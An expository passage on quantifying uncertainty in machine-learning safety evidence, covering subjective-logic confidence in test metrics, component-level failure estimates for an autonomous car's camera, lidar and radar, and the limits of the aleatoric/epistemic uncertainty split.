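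Reporting only the measured rate makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) addresses this with subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In its usual form, r successes and s failures give a belief of r/(r + s + 2), a disbelief of s/(r + s + 2) and an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2). A classifier that gets 19 of 20 test pictures right and one that gets 1,900 of 2,000 right both have an accuracy of 95%, but the uncertainty is 0.09 for the small test and 0.001 for the large one. The paper's framework combines the main test result with secondary evidence about its quality, and its experiments show that single figures for common metrics tend to overestimate performance. The method is a useful correction, but it can't replace judgement. In their 2023 paper, the same two researchers pointed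 out that calculating confidence requires reliable input values, which are themselves uncertain and partly subjective.

Testing the whole car for very rare failures can take a large fleet many years. Werling and colleagues reduce the testing needed by testing components separately. In their simplified example, a car has a camera, a lidar (which measures distances with a laser) and a radar, and it brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, because the method allows for the chance that even a sensor with no misses will eventually fail. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is 1.1 in 100,000. Tests of the complete car would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to give the same estimate.

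The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that failures are independent. If thick fog blinds two of the sensors in one encounter in 10,000, the failure probability is about ten times the estimate, but there is a 90% chance that 1,000 test encounters include no such fog. Two networks trained on the same pictures could similarly fail on the same inputs. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their full framework includes a separate step for dependent failures.

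A developer can also test a monitor directly on specific kinds of unfamiliar object. If the monitor catches all of 300 different deer, the upper bound on its miss rate for deer is about 1%. Testing ten kinds of object this way takes 3,000 encounters, which few developers could arrange with real animals and fallen loads. Burton and Herd suggest using synthetic pictures, but warn that these may not resemble the real environment closely enough. The developer then also needs evidence that a monitor that catches simulated deer catches real ones. However many tests the developer runs, the results don't support claims about kinds of object that weren't tested.

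### What the split still offers

The two figures can still be useful during development. Choosing pictures by the epistemic figure has improved training in several experiments, and a developer who can label only 1,000 of a million pictures needs some way to choose them. If the figure leads to a poor choice, the developer loses some labelling time and finds out when the next network is no better. But a wrong figure in an acceptance claim could leave people at risk for years before anyone notices.

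The split also gives engineers a list of causes to investigate. When the aleatoric figure is high, they can check for a dirty lens, a long exposure, labels that people disagree on, or a measurement that the car doesn't take. When the epistemic figure is high, they can look for rare objects, new places and weaknesses in training. Since each figure often includes some of both kinds of uncertainty, it makes sense to check the whole list in either case, starting with the causes listed for the larger figure.

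Barrett and colleagues call this kind of simplification a "felicitous falsehood", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for an idealisation that isn't strictly true but may be true enough for the decision at hand. They ask engineers to list the felicitous falsehoods in a safety argument and justify each one for that decision. A developer could list the split as one, noting that it is accurate enough to choose next month's pictures and that no claim about the car's safety depends on it.
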